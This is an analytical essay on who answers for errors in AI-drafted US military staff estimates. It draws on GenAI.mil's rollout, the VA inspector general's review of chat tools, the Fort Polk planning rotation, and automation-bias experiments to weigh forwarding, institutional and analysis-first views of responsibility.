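The institutional view depends heavily on the fact that the Defense Department urged staff officers to use language models. On 9 December 2025, the day GenAI.mil opened, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the whole department a memo telling everyone to log in, learn the system and "incorporate it into your workflows immediately". He wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reports that a message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on people's screens, and that some staff in one Army office wondered whether their computers had been hacked.

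About a week after the launch, people told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had yet to issue comprehensive guides or formal training, beyond a ban on uploading personal data. One defense official said the Google product seemed to draw on stored web pages by default, and thought the average user would not know to look for the setting that turned this off. Google pointed to a document about how it selects the material but did not answer detailed questions. If the official was right, a major could have checked a draft for errors in the battalions' figures without suspecting that another line came from an old web page. Whoever chose the default was in a much better position than the major to prevent that.

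These accounts come from a few mostly anonymous people in the first days of a new system, and not all of them describe compulsion. A senior Army official said the department-wide mandate made this launch feel less optional than earlier ones. But a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said, "I don't feel forced to use it," and had decided to wait for proper instructions. An infantry corporal had used the tool to write standing procedures for his company and had won praise for it. A major whose colonel asks every morning what the staff is doing with AI probably feels more pressure to use it than they did.

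Praise for speed may have more effect than an order, because it changes how long people expect the work to take. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has cited reports to Congress as a success. According to TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can*, he described loading the papers into the system and having it draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. The Pentagon sent Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, and Michael considers many of them repetitive and little read. He said the rules on using AI had been unclear, "so we just blew through that".

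Michael was promoting the tool, and his figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Staff still have to review what they send, and it isn't clear whether the five hours include that review. This may not matter much for a report that hardly anyone reads. But a commander who has heard that a model does in five hours what used to take 200 may start asking for estimates in a fortieth of the time. If the section then cannot check its figures, the commander would answer for the deadline on the institutional view, and perhaps Michael for the expectation.

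### Whether the major is a moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, named the worry behind the institutional view in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can play a similar part in an automated system. When the system fails, the nearest person is blamed despite having had only limited control over what happened, and the technology and the organisation behind it keep their reputations.

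Two of her cases were the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed, and they cut back the cooling water. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but Elish complained that public discussion focused on those mistakes and gave little attention to the misleading panel, or to the automation that had left pilots with so little practice flying by hand.

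A major with a draft estimate has far more control than those pilots had. The major can open the second battalion's report, change 21,000 to 12,000, or throw the draft away and write another, and isn't responding to an emergency. If the reports sat on the major's desk all afternoon, calling the major a crumple zone would excuse ordinary carelessness.

However, the power to change any figure in a draft is only useful to someone who knows which figure is wrong. Suppose the division installs an AI agent that pulls the battalions' figures straight into the running estimate, and the S4 section stops receiving the reports. The major can still rewrite any line but has no way to verify it. A major who has the reports but only twenty minutes to check them, or who has standing orders to use the model's estimate, is in nearly the same position. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits these majors well,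 even though each could legally have rejected the draft.

So the term "crumple zone" applies only to staff officers who lacked the sources, the time or the freedom to say no. It can also apply to a colonel who did not pick the model and had an instruction from the Defense Secretary to use it daily. If the general blames the colonel alone and asks nothing about the tool, the commander-only view just makes the colonel the crumple zone instead of an officer two ranks below.

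### What an auditor made of leaving safety to users

As far as is known, no published audit has examined machine-drafted staff estimates. The closest parallel comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces. It gave its medical staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they used to draft clinical notes and summarise patients' care. Like the major, the doctors and nurses had a fluent draft and a duty to get it right.

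The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that VA leaders likened the tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for them. One leader said that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The review rejects the comparison. A search engine finds links to existing pages, whereas these tools transform their sources into new text, such as an entry in a patient's record. A program that finds the second battalion's report differs in the same way from one that writes a paragraph about the battalion's fuel.

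VA's treatment of a similar tool made the comparison harder to defend. It was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a doctor's appointment and drafts the note. VA classed the scribe as high-impact, which meant it had to be tested in advance, monitored for performance and given extra human oversight. VA required none of this for the chat tools, although staff were using them for much the same thing. The auditors reviewed 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and judged 79 to be clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing notes.

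VA also had no way of telling afterwards which records a model had helped to write. The auditors searched an incident system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. The tools may have harmed nobody, or staff may equally have filed AI errors under other headings, which VA's patient-safety specialist thought possible. The report therefore contains no evidence that leaving safety to users led to injuries, and the inspector general states that its findings do not establish legal liability. It did find that VA could not have detected a pattern of errors if there had been one. On paper, the US Army is better placed, because its record-keeping rules require system owners to keep prompts and outputs.

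In its reply, VA promised guidance by April 2027 that would cover testing, monitoring and training as well as staff responsibilities, with penalties for misuse. This would give duties to the organisation as well as to its users. The inspector general's office had already taken on both kinds of duty when its team used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. It prepared the tool before anyone relied on it, using prompts that it describes as standardised and evaluated. The team then compared the output with the source material and, as a forwarding officer should, "took full responsibility" for the published report.

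### Dividing the duties by control

The main objection to the institutional view is that sharing responsibility for an estimate among everyone leaves no one accountable. The major blames the deadline, the colonel blames the order to use the tool, and the Pentagon office that supplied it replies that users were supposed to verify everything. Each of them has a point, and no one loses a job. Under the forwarding view, it is at least clear whom to ask. A major who expects the institution to share the blame may also check less.

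In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for it. Thompson wanted to look at what each official had done and could have done differently, rather than blame the person at the top for everything or blame the whole group. Defenders of the institutional view can reply in the same way, by giving each person a duty that matches what he or she controlled.

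The Pentagon partly adopted this view in its September 2026 instruction on software, which also keeps developers accountable for AI-written code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, quotes another sentence from it, under which using such code "does not absolve the developer or the government" of responsibility for the result. The military services and other parts of the department must work out the risks of each AI use, verify a tool's performance before fielding it and keep monitoring it. Software teams must record which models and versions they used. "The government" does not identify a particular person an executive officer could contact, but the instruction does give the programmer and the organisation separate duties.

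The same approach to the fuel estimate might look like this:

| What went wrong | Who controlled it | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| The major had the reports all afternoon and never opened them | The major | The unchecked figure |
| The colonel brought the briefing forward and left twenty minutes for review | The colonel | The deadline |
| New software stopped the battalions' reports from reaching the S4 section | The division officer who approved it | Removing the means of checking |
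| The supplying office knew that the model miscopied figures from long files and warned nobody | The head of that office | The missing warning |

In all four cases the major still controls what he or she tells the colonel. The major can say in a few seconds that nobody has checked the second battalion's figure. If the colonel hears that and orders the northern route anyway, the colonel has knowingly taken the risk. A major who says nothing is responsible for staying silent, even if no one could have found the error in the time available. The colonel's responsibility does not reduce the major's, because their failures are separate.

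Some duties have to be handled above the brigade. A major can't ask Google how it tested its model, but the Pentagon can make answering such questions a condition of sale. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the government will write the themes of the June memorandum, including assurance and accountability, into its contracts. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers standard wording for obtaining documents about language models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relays DefenseScoop's reporting. The wording is meant to enforce the administration's rules on "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. One of those rules is that a model should be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis,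 so the documents might also be of some use to a staff section deciding how far to trust a number.

Dividing duties this way doesn't settle which errors review "could not have caught". After the brigade has run dry, everyone knows that the second battalion's report was the one to open. A fair investigator would have to ask what a competent major without that knowledge could have checked in the time available, which depends on how long checking takes.

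The upper levels are also harder to hold to account than the lower ones. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. The ten projects included weapons and surveillance tools, so they are a poor guide to GenAI.mil, but the staff shortage affects the whole department.

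An executive officer can question the major on the evening the fuel runs out, but nobody in the brigade can summon the head of a Pentagon office. Auditors can question that office, but they take much longer. For example, the VA's inspector general began its review in October 2025 and issued a first warning three months later, but the department's target for fixing the problems is eighteen months after the review began.

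## The view that people must do the analysis before a model drafts

The forwarding view and the institutional view both concern who should answer for a finished draft. Some officers and planners think starting there is too late. They believe a staff officer can answer only for reasoning he or she could explain without the draft. In their view, a model may put an officer's thinking into the Army's format or pull facts out of a long order, but the judgements should come from the officer.

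Suppose the colonel reads the fuel estimate and asks the S4, "Why north?" An S4 who did the subtraction can say that the fuel on hand covers the northern route without a convoy. An S4 who only approved a model's recommendation may remember little beyond the recommendation itself. If the second battalion's figure is wrong, both answers are wrong, so being able to explain an estimate doesn't make it accurate. But the S4 who did the subtraction can name the numbers behind the answer, and the colonel can ask where they came from.

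### The rotation at Fort Polk

The fullest account of a staff working roughly this way is *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), written for West Point's Modern War Institute by three captains in the 3rd Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division. In April 2026 the brigade fought a mock war against the Army's resident opposing force at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The paper, published that same month, describes the staff's work.

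Twelve hours into one planning cycle, a brigade's lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a complicated defence for twenty minutes. He covered the terrain, the routes, the firing positions and what units would do if the plan changed, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A program transcribed the discussion, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order, in the correct format.

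The brigade produced three complete orders during the rotation, each in about 23 hours. That pace met the Army's rule of leaving two-thirds of the planning time to subordinate units. The staff also used AI to find tasks and deadlines in the division's order, to prepare material for the mission analysis briefing, and to keep timelines and task lists consistent whenever the plan changed. At a meeting, the executive officer asked the staff awkward questions that a tool had written, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

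The plans officer worked out the courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without asking a model for any. The brigade also did not let a model write the commander's intent (the statement of what the operation is for and how it should end), accept risk, authorise fires or sign orders. The captains justified these limits on principle, saying that the Army commissions officers to carry command responsibility and that nobody can delegate it to a machine.

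Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, gave reporters a more practical reason. He said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are no good for developing courses of action (transcript in Wright, 2026, *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*). A model that could read terrain well would remove that objection but not the captains'. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) notes that AI experts and some in the military often promote developing courses of action as a main use for the technology, so commanders will probably feel some pressure to try using models for it again. Bell agreed with the captains about the commander's intent, which he called "my responsibility."

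Although people had done the thinking, the AI output still contained errors. The captains reported:

- wrong unit designations
- inverted phase lines, which are lines on the map that commanders use to coordinate movement
- invented names for control measures, the boundaries, checkpoints and other markings that regulate an operation
- travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes

Any of these errors in a published order could have led units to miss a meeting point or fire on their own side. The captains wrote that the section chiefs caught them because they refused to treat the output as validated. The output therefore still had to be checked even though people had done the analysis first, but a plans officer who has just described a defence aloud is unusually likely to notice that two of its phase lines are swapped.

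Lajeunesse and colleagues want brigades to appoint "named validators by product class", meaning a specific person to check each type of document, such as orders or timelines. They also want one authoritative version of every document and a record of changes to it. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these safeguards is worse off than one that does not use AI. They do not say what a validator's name on a document would certify.

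This is all a staff's report on itself, and one of the three captains was the brigade's innovation officer. No similar brigade did the same planning without AI for comparison. The captains don't say how many errors the staff caught or missed. They credit the catches to training and discipline, "not luck", but they can't be sure of that without knowing how many errors got through.

### Explaining a conclusion without the draft

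In *Automating the Action Officer*, Samuel Canter (2026), a civilian planner at the Pentagon, links accountability to the order of work. He writes about Pentagon staff whose daily work is writing papers, giving briefings and coordinating between offices. He divides a task into five stages: someone states a requirement, an office assigns it, an officer analyses it, the officer delivers a product, and someone follows it through. He would gladly automate parts of this process, such as assigning tasks, which he expects a program with access to the organisation charts and regulations to do faster and more accurately than a person.

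Canter considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate. He says officers should first work out the who, what, when, where and why of a problem themselves, and only then use a model to go deeper. Otherwise, he warns, the staff "can't explain how they reached a conclusion" except by pasting in the model's text. His case rests mainly on his own experience. His example is a plan to merge several streams of reporting into one decision tool. The plan failed at all five stages without the use of AI, so it is better evidence of how staff work goes wrong than of how models affect it.

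Taken strictly, the argument would also rule out ordinary staff work. A major who briefs a lieutenant's fuel estimate may not be able to rebuild it from memory, but this is acceptable because the major can send for the lieutenant. A more workable version is that somebody in the section must be able to explain each judgement in the estimate, and the forwarding officer must know who. If the lieutenant got the recommendation from a model, the captain tidied the wording and the major briefed it, there may be nobody who can explain it.

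*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked a model for a solution as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to see the flaw. Even then, one of them deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before they give it to a model, and to stop using the model if they begin to lose their understanding of the plan. They call their evidence anecdotal, and the model was GPT-4o, which is now old. A newer model might have allowed for the resource limits, but the player's answer would still have been a poor explanation of the plan.

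Asking officers to explain their reasoning afterwards is a weaker test than it sounds, because people lose track of which ideas were theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people came up with ideas and developed them, sometimes with AI. They remembered who had done what least accurately when they had shared the work with AI. When AI supplied the idea and the person developed it, the estimated chance of correctly remembering who had developed it was 79 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when AI did both. A major who has read a draft three times may explain it fluently and believe the reasoning is his or her own. The Fort Polk method has an advantage here that the captains don't claim, because its transcript records what the plans officer thought before any draft existed.

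### Trade-offs behind a tidy plan

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) draws on his work as a Marine planner at US Forces Japan to argue that a plan can have every figure right and still hide the decision the commander has to make. Language models are very good at producing balanced plans that give every objective some attention. But a commander has to decide which objective matters most and which risk to accept, and more data can't settle that because someone with authority must make the choice. When a plan already looks complete, a staff can brief it before anyone has chosen.

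Suppose the fuel figures in the S4's estimate were correct after all. A model might write, defensibly, that the northern route offers the best balance of speed and supply, but leave out that the brigade would reach the town with less than half a day's fuel, on a road that no convoy can use. If told this, the colonel might prefer the slower southern road, yet a major who checked every number against the reports would have found nothing to correct.

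Denzel also relies on his own experience with campaign plans, which are much broader than a brigade's. He has seen staffs accept coherent machine recommendations as a substitute for a decision, but he doesn't say how often.

Denzel would still allow models in early planning. His team had them draft several competing accounts of what US Forces Japan was for, since the headquarters deals with military readiness, the alliance, policy and diplomacy all at once. Each account was orderly but failed somewhere, usually because it ranked one role below another. The planners recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own mission. They could try and discard so many versions because a model produced each one with little effort. He would therefore let a model draft first, as long as the staff then shows the commander where each draft fails and what the commander still has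 to decide.

### Where drafting turns into judging

Marine Corps University made this principle a rule in its policy letter of June 2026. Students, faculty and staff may use AI to improve the structure, clarity, grammar and style of their own work, but not to replace their "own foundational analysis, critical thought, or expression". The policy otherwise favours AI use. Teachers who want to restrict AI for an assignment must justify it in writing, and the university encourages staff to use AI for the "synthesis of information" and for data analysis. A logistics officer might reasonably ask what foundational analysis remains after a model has synthesised the reports and analysed the data, since the policy's glossary does not define the term.

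The captains' list of clerical jobs raises the same difficulty because it includes finding the "specified and implied tasks" in the division's order. The order states the specified tasks but not the implied ones. If the division orders the brigade to take a town across a river, somebody has to realise that the brigade must first secure a bridge. The captains did have people validate the output, but it is easier to check the tasks on a list than to notice that one is missing.

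Even putting speech into the Army's format involves some judgement. If the plans officer says "hold the ridge", a model might write "retain" or "block". Under Army doctrine, a company told to retain the ridge must keep the enemy off it, while one told to block from there must stop the enemy getting past.

Drafting is hardest to separate from judging in the list of facts that opens a running estimate. Suppose one of the day's reports says that the southern road floods after heavy rain, and the model leaves this out as a minor detail. The S4 can then do every calculation by hand, recommend the southern route and explain the recommendation without notes, while unaware of the danger to the convoy. The S4 has met the explanation test, but the model made the most important judgement when it left out the flooding.

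Some evidence suggests that models and people differ in which information they select as important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested what models kept when summarising texts at set lengths. Each model was highly consistent in what it treated as important, and the models' choices were largely similar, but they matched human judgments only weakly. If a major asks a second model to check the first one's list of facts, it may therefore miss the same fact. The tests used simple prompts and did not involve staff officers, so a staff section that told the model what its commander cared about might get a better list.

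At Fort Polk, selection involved more reports than any staff section could have read. Bell told reporters that drone sensors produced more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days and that the brigade processed all of them with AI. That is about one report every 35 seconds, day and night. The plans officer built his courses of action by hand around the enemy's positions, but some of what he knew about those positions had presumably come through the intelligence section's bot.

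Defenders of the analysis-first view can reply that people should decide in advance which facts matter. A logistics section could list what every fuel estimate must contain, including the state of the roads, and the S4 could check any fact that would change the recommendation against the original report. This is practical with three fuel reports and a few route reports. With 25,000 sightings, officers could check at most a sample of what the program had left out, so an intelligence section would have to accept some machine judgement or do without most of its reports.

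### The case for using models to widen the options

Others think a model is most useful in the early analysis that this view reserves for people. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws lessons from the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College, where a small number of students had access to a language model during four planning exercises in 2024–25. The students used it most during mission analysis, when a planning team is still trying to widen its range of ideas. They were also keener to use it outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer said he turned to it much more readily when an exercise made him a supply or information planner.

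The students often consulted one another and forgot about the model. To prevent this, Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed checkpoints at which a team must bring in AI output, including the comparison of courses of action and the assessment of risk. They also recommend that team members compare their own analysis with the model's at every step. Their evidence comes from student surveys and the vendor's usage figures, which show when students used the tool and how useful they thought it was, but not whether their plans improved.

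You can't compare your own analysis with a model's unless you have done some, so this advice is closer to Canter's than it appears. The two sides do disagree about the artillery officer in the supply job. He is most willing to rely on the model in the field where he is least able to explain or check its answer. Chapa and Cantu could reply that he would otherwise be guessing, and that a brigade short of logistics officers still needs a fuel estimate. Canter could answer that the officer should ask the model how to work out a fuel estimate and then do the subtraction himself.

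An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College gave AI much more of the analysis to do. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the instructor Thad Weist and the student Major Skyler Kepley, compares fourteen students who used the usual method with two who built AI agents. The agents wrote running estimates, listed facts and assumptions, identified tasks and proposed criteria for judging courses of action. The fourteen took about five hours, and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents.

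Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90 per cent if they left out the slides that relied heavily on graphics. The AI briefing lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, and they blamed this on gaps in the agents' instructions. Their rating measures how closely the AI briefing resembled the students' work, so a mistake in both briefings would have raised the score. The agent that compiled the final slides had no direct access to the original orders and worked only from what the other agents had written.

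They accept the main objections, which are that officers could lose their skills, trust polished text too readily, or miss trade-offs that a staff would have exposed by arguing. They propose human validation as the remedy, and expect officers freed from routine synthesis to spend more time on framing problems and ethical judgement. People who want the analysis done first would reply that officers learn to frame problems partly by writing running estimates and testing assumptions, and that a staff of two argues less than a staff of fourteen. Much depends on how well human validation works, which controlled studies of review can test better than a classroom exercise.

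It is also unclear how much models widen the options. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than texts people wrote alone in 19 of 28 comparisons, even though participants had put a lot of work into changing the first draft. If the same is true of plans, one staff might gain new options while staffs across the Army drift towards the same few, which an enemy could learn to expect. Wilcox and Metcalf saw a model fail to widen the discussion in an exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan, and the person running the exercise had to point it out. Denzel's experience in Japan is a fair counterexample, though the planners there got their insight by studying where the drafts failed.

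Both sides could probably accept a rule that the officer commits to a view before the model suggests alternatives. This need not take long. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. One group could not get generated text until they had stated a position and a supporting argument. They spent longer writing than people with an ordinary chatbot but less time on a later error-finding task, and the total time did not differ significantly. The S4 might likewise write "North, because it needs no convoy" before asking the model for other options.

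Even a rule this light could lead to worse estimates when time is short. According to *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time tended to write worse essays if they had a model from the start, and did best if they got it only after working alone. People without enough time did best with the model from the start. An S4 with twenty minutes may therefore produce a better estimate by starting from a model's draft. On the analysis-first view, the S4 should then tell the colonel that nobody in the section has worked through the problem independently.

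## Whether a reviewing officer can catch a model's errors

On any of these views, somebody has to find the wrong fuel figure before the colonel acts on it. Holding the major accountable seems fair if a competent major would normally catch a model's mistakes. If majors usually miss them, more of the fault lies with whoever fielded the model, and the case for making the staff do its own analysis first is stronger. How often majors catch these mistakes is a question of fact, but most of the evidence comes from people who are not staff officers.

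A real review needs an officer who knows the subject well enough to recognise a mistake, can open the reports and manuals behind the draft, and has time to read them. If any of these is missing, the result is nominal review, in which the officer approves the draft without checking its substance.

### An outdated manual and a medical officer

The clearest example of an error that only a knowledgeable reviewer could catch is Stenson's account of a doctrine-test question at Fort Leavenworth. The model had used an outdated manual, and only an expert noticed. Such mistakes are hard to see because the text agrees with a genuine Army publication. A diligent reviewer could have looked the point up in the old manual and found it there, and would have had to know that the manual was out of date to object.

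The story gives no error rate, since Stenson doesn't say how many other questions the model wrote. It also comes from an office whose staff work on doctrine all day, and even they "are not necessarily experts in each subject", according to Task & Purpose. The directorate plans to train a "master gunner" in each of its divisions, someone highly skilled with AI tools. That person could explain why a model mixes up its sources, but wouldn't necessarily know that the manual on river crossings had changed.

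An exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College went much further in using a model in place of expertise. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), also by Thad Weist, describes how 61 students played a division's staff for two weeks while a single Medical Service officer played the corps, the headquarters above them. The officer was not an expert in gathering intelligence, choosing targets or combining attack aircraft with artillery and ground troops. An AI system on the Army's Vantage platform, loaded with doctrine, the corps order and the division's own slides, produced the corps's daily updates, damage assessments and guidance. The intelligence and executive summaries averaged twenty pages with the model, up from rarely more than three in earlier years.

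Weist calls the officer's guidance "high-quality" and "doctrinally grounded", but he doesn't report any check of its accuracy. This mattered less in the exercise than it would in war, because much of what the model wrote was the scenario itself. When it added a mass migration in the division's rear area, the students had to deal with it as fact. A real corps staff would have had to check whether there were any refugees. The medical officer could judge whether the updates were clear and kept the exercise moving, but might not have noticed a wrong range for a rocket launcher. Weist warns that using a model this way may encourage officers to accept its work uncritically and lead to "voluminous but shallow products".

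Another group of students at the college noticed a possible error without an intelligence officer. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes how they used Claude, a commercial model made by Anthropic, to judge which of five courses of action an enemy was following. After forty pieces of information, the model's report put the probability of an envelopment at 60 to 65 per cent. The students thought it had given too little weight to the enemy's bridging equipment on a different route. Raising that doubt didn't require intelligence training, so officers from other branches may know enough to challenge parts of an estimate outside their own field. The students left the model's assessment unchanged to see how later reports would affect it, and the article doesn't reveal who was right.

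The students could have this argument partly because they knew which documents the model had been given. They had loaded every scenario document into the project themselves, and had told the model to cite its sources and to stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory. By contrast, DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* notes that it was unclear which data the doctrine writers' tools were drawing on.

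Weist's exercise also shows how sources can become useless for checking even when they are easy to open. The staff fed the model's summaries back into the system as reference material, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's moves five days ahead. If an early summary had put a rocket battalion in the wrong valley, later ones could have repeated the error, and an officer who compared them would have found that they agreed. The officer could have caught the mistake only by checking the original report, if it was still available.

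### How often people accept wrong advice

Even a reviewer who could check a draft may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine missed. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (preprint 2023, published 2024) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most cases, the person then saw an opinion attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

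Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If staff officers are similar, one who has used GenAI.mil for a few weeks may check its work less well than one who has never used it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the first survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers after advice a little over half as often as this group did. They also took more notice of how reliable the adviser was supposed to be, changing 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The public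 changed its answers about equally often in both cases.

In the easier rounds, where anyone could compare the aircraft with the guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and her co-authors conclude that the cadets were less prone to this, and think that West Point's training in AI may help to explain it. But their tables show that in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 per cent, about what guessing would score, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets may have resisted bad advice largely because they could do the task, in which case the study is better evidence for the value of knowing the subject than for the value of courses on AI.

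There are other reasons for caution. The surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The task is also very different from staff work. All the evidence about an aircraft is in one picture, but a major checking a fuel figure has to find the report that contains the evidence for it.

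More discouraging results come from civilians solving puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that one stops reasoning about the question. They used seven short problems with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

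In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and a confident wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

| | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

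When the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it followed its answer about 80 per cent of the time. People with access to it were also more confident in their answers (77 per cent) than people working alone (65 per cent), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

These people seemed to have everything a reviewer needs. The problem contained all the information, the arithmetic was simple, and there was no time limit. The 80 per cent figure probably exaggerates the harm, because people chose when to ask and may have asked mostly when they were stuck. Many of them would have got the answer wrong anyway. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer measure, and it is still large. Nobody had told them to look for errors, so an officer ordered to review a draft ought to do better. GPT-4o is an old model, but that makes little difference here because the researchers chose its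 mistakes.

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a second experiment by Shaw and Nave, in which half of the 485 participants had only thirty seconds for each problem. Time pressure lowered accuracy overall. Correct advice from the chatbot made up for some of the loss, but faulty advice still reduced accuracy. In a third experiment, with 450 people, half received 20 cents for each correct answer and found out at once whether they were right. Rejection of faulty advice rose from 20 to 42 per cent. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the instant feedback. Staff officers rarely get such feedback, and the major finds out that the fuel figure was wrong only when the vehicles run out of fuel.

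Subject knowledge helps a reviewing officer catch a model's errors but doesn't guarantee it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied incidents involving Tesla's autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defence. They warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. A major reviewing an estimate may therefore be slower to tell the colonel that a figure is unchecked.

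Reviewers can also fail by trusting a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Army's instruction to distrust all outputs, if taken too literally, could likewise lead a major to replace a correct fuel figure with a wrong one.

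No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted errors staff officers find in a model-written estimate. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had civilians judge whether AI-generated plans and drafts were ready to use, prompted them to examine the assumptions or ask what-if questions, and recorded whether they changed their minds. Both prompts would suit the fuel estimate, which assumes for the southern route that a convoy arrives on time.

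### The US Air Force's trials of machine plans

The US Air Force has compared plans by people and machines in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The trials used custom-built planning software, so they are only a rough guide to what a general chatbot would do with an S4's reports.

The second trial, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, involved matching aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that the tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the machine plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports Claude's example of the sort of error involved, a plan that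 uses a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather. Such a plan can name a suitable aircraft, a real target and a weapon that would work on a clear day, so a reviewer has to know how the sensor works and check the forecast to find the flaw.

The U.S. Air Force's own release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive. It described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and reported that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. It also mentioned a case in which 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. The release doesn't link the 70 per cent to the 6,000 solutions. If that rate applies to them, about 1,800 were invalid, and an officer spending a minute on each solution would have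 needed 100 hours to check them all. In practice, the officer would look at only the first few on the list, so the software would have done most of the choosing.

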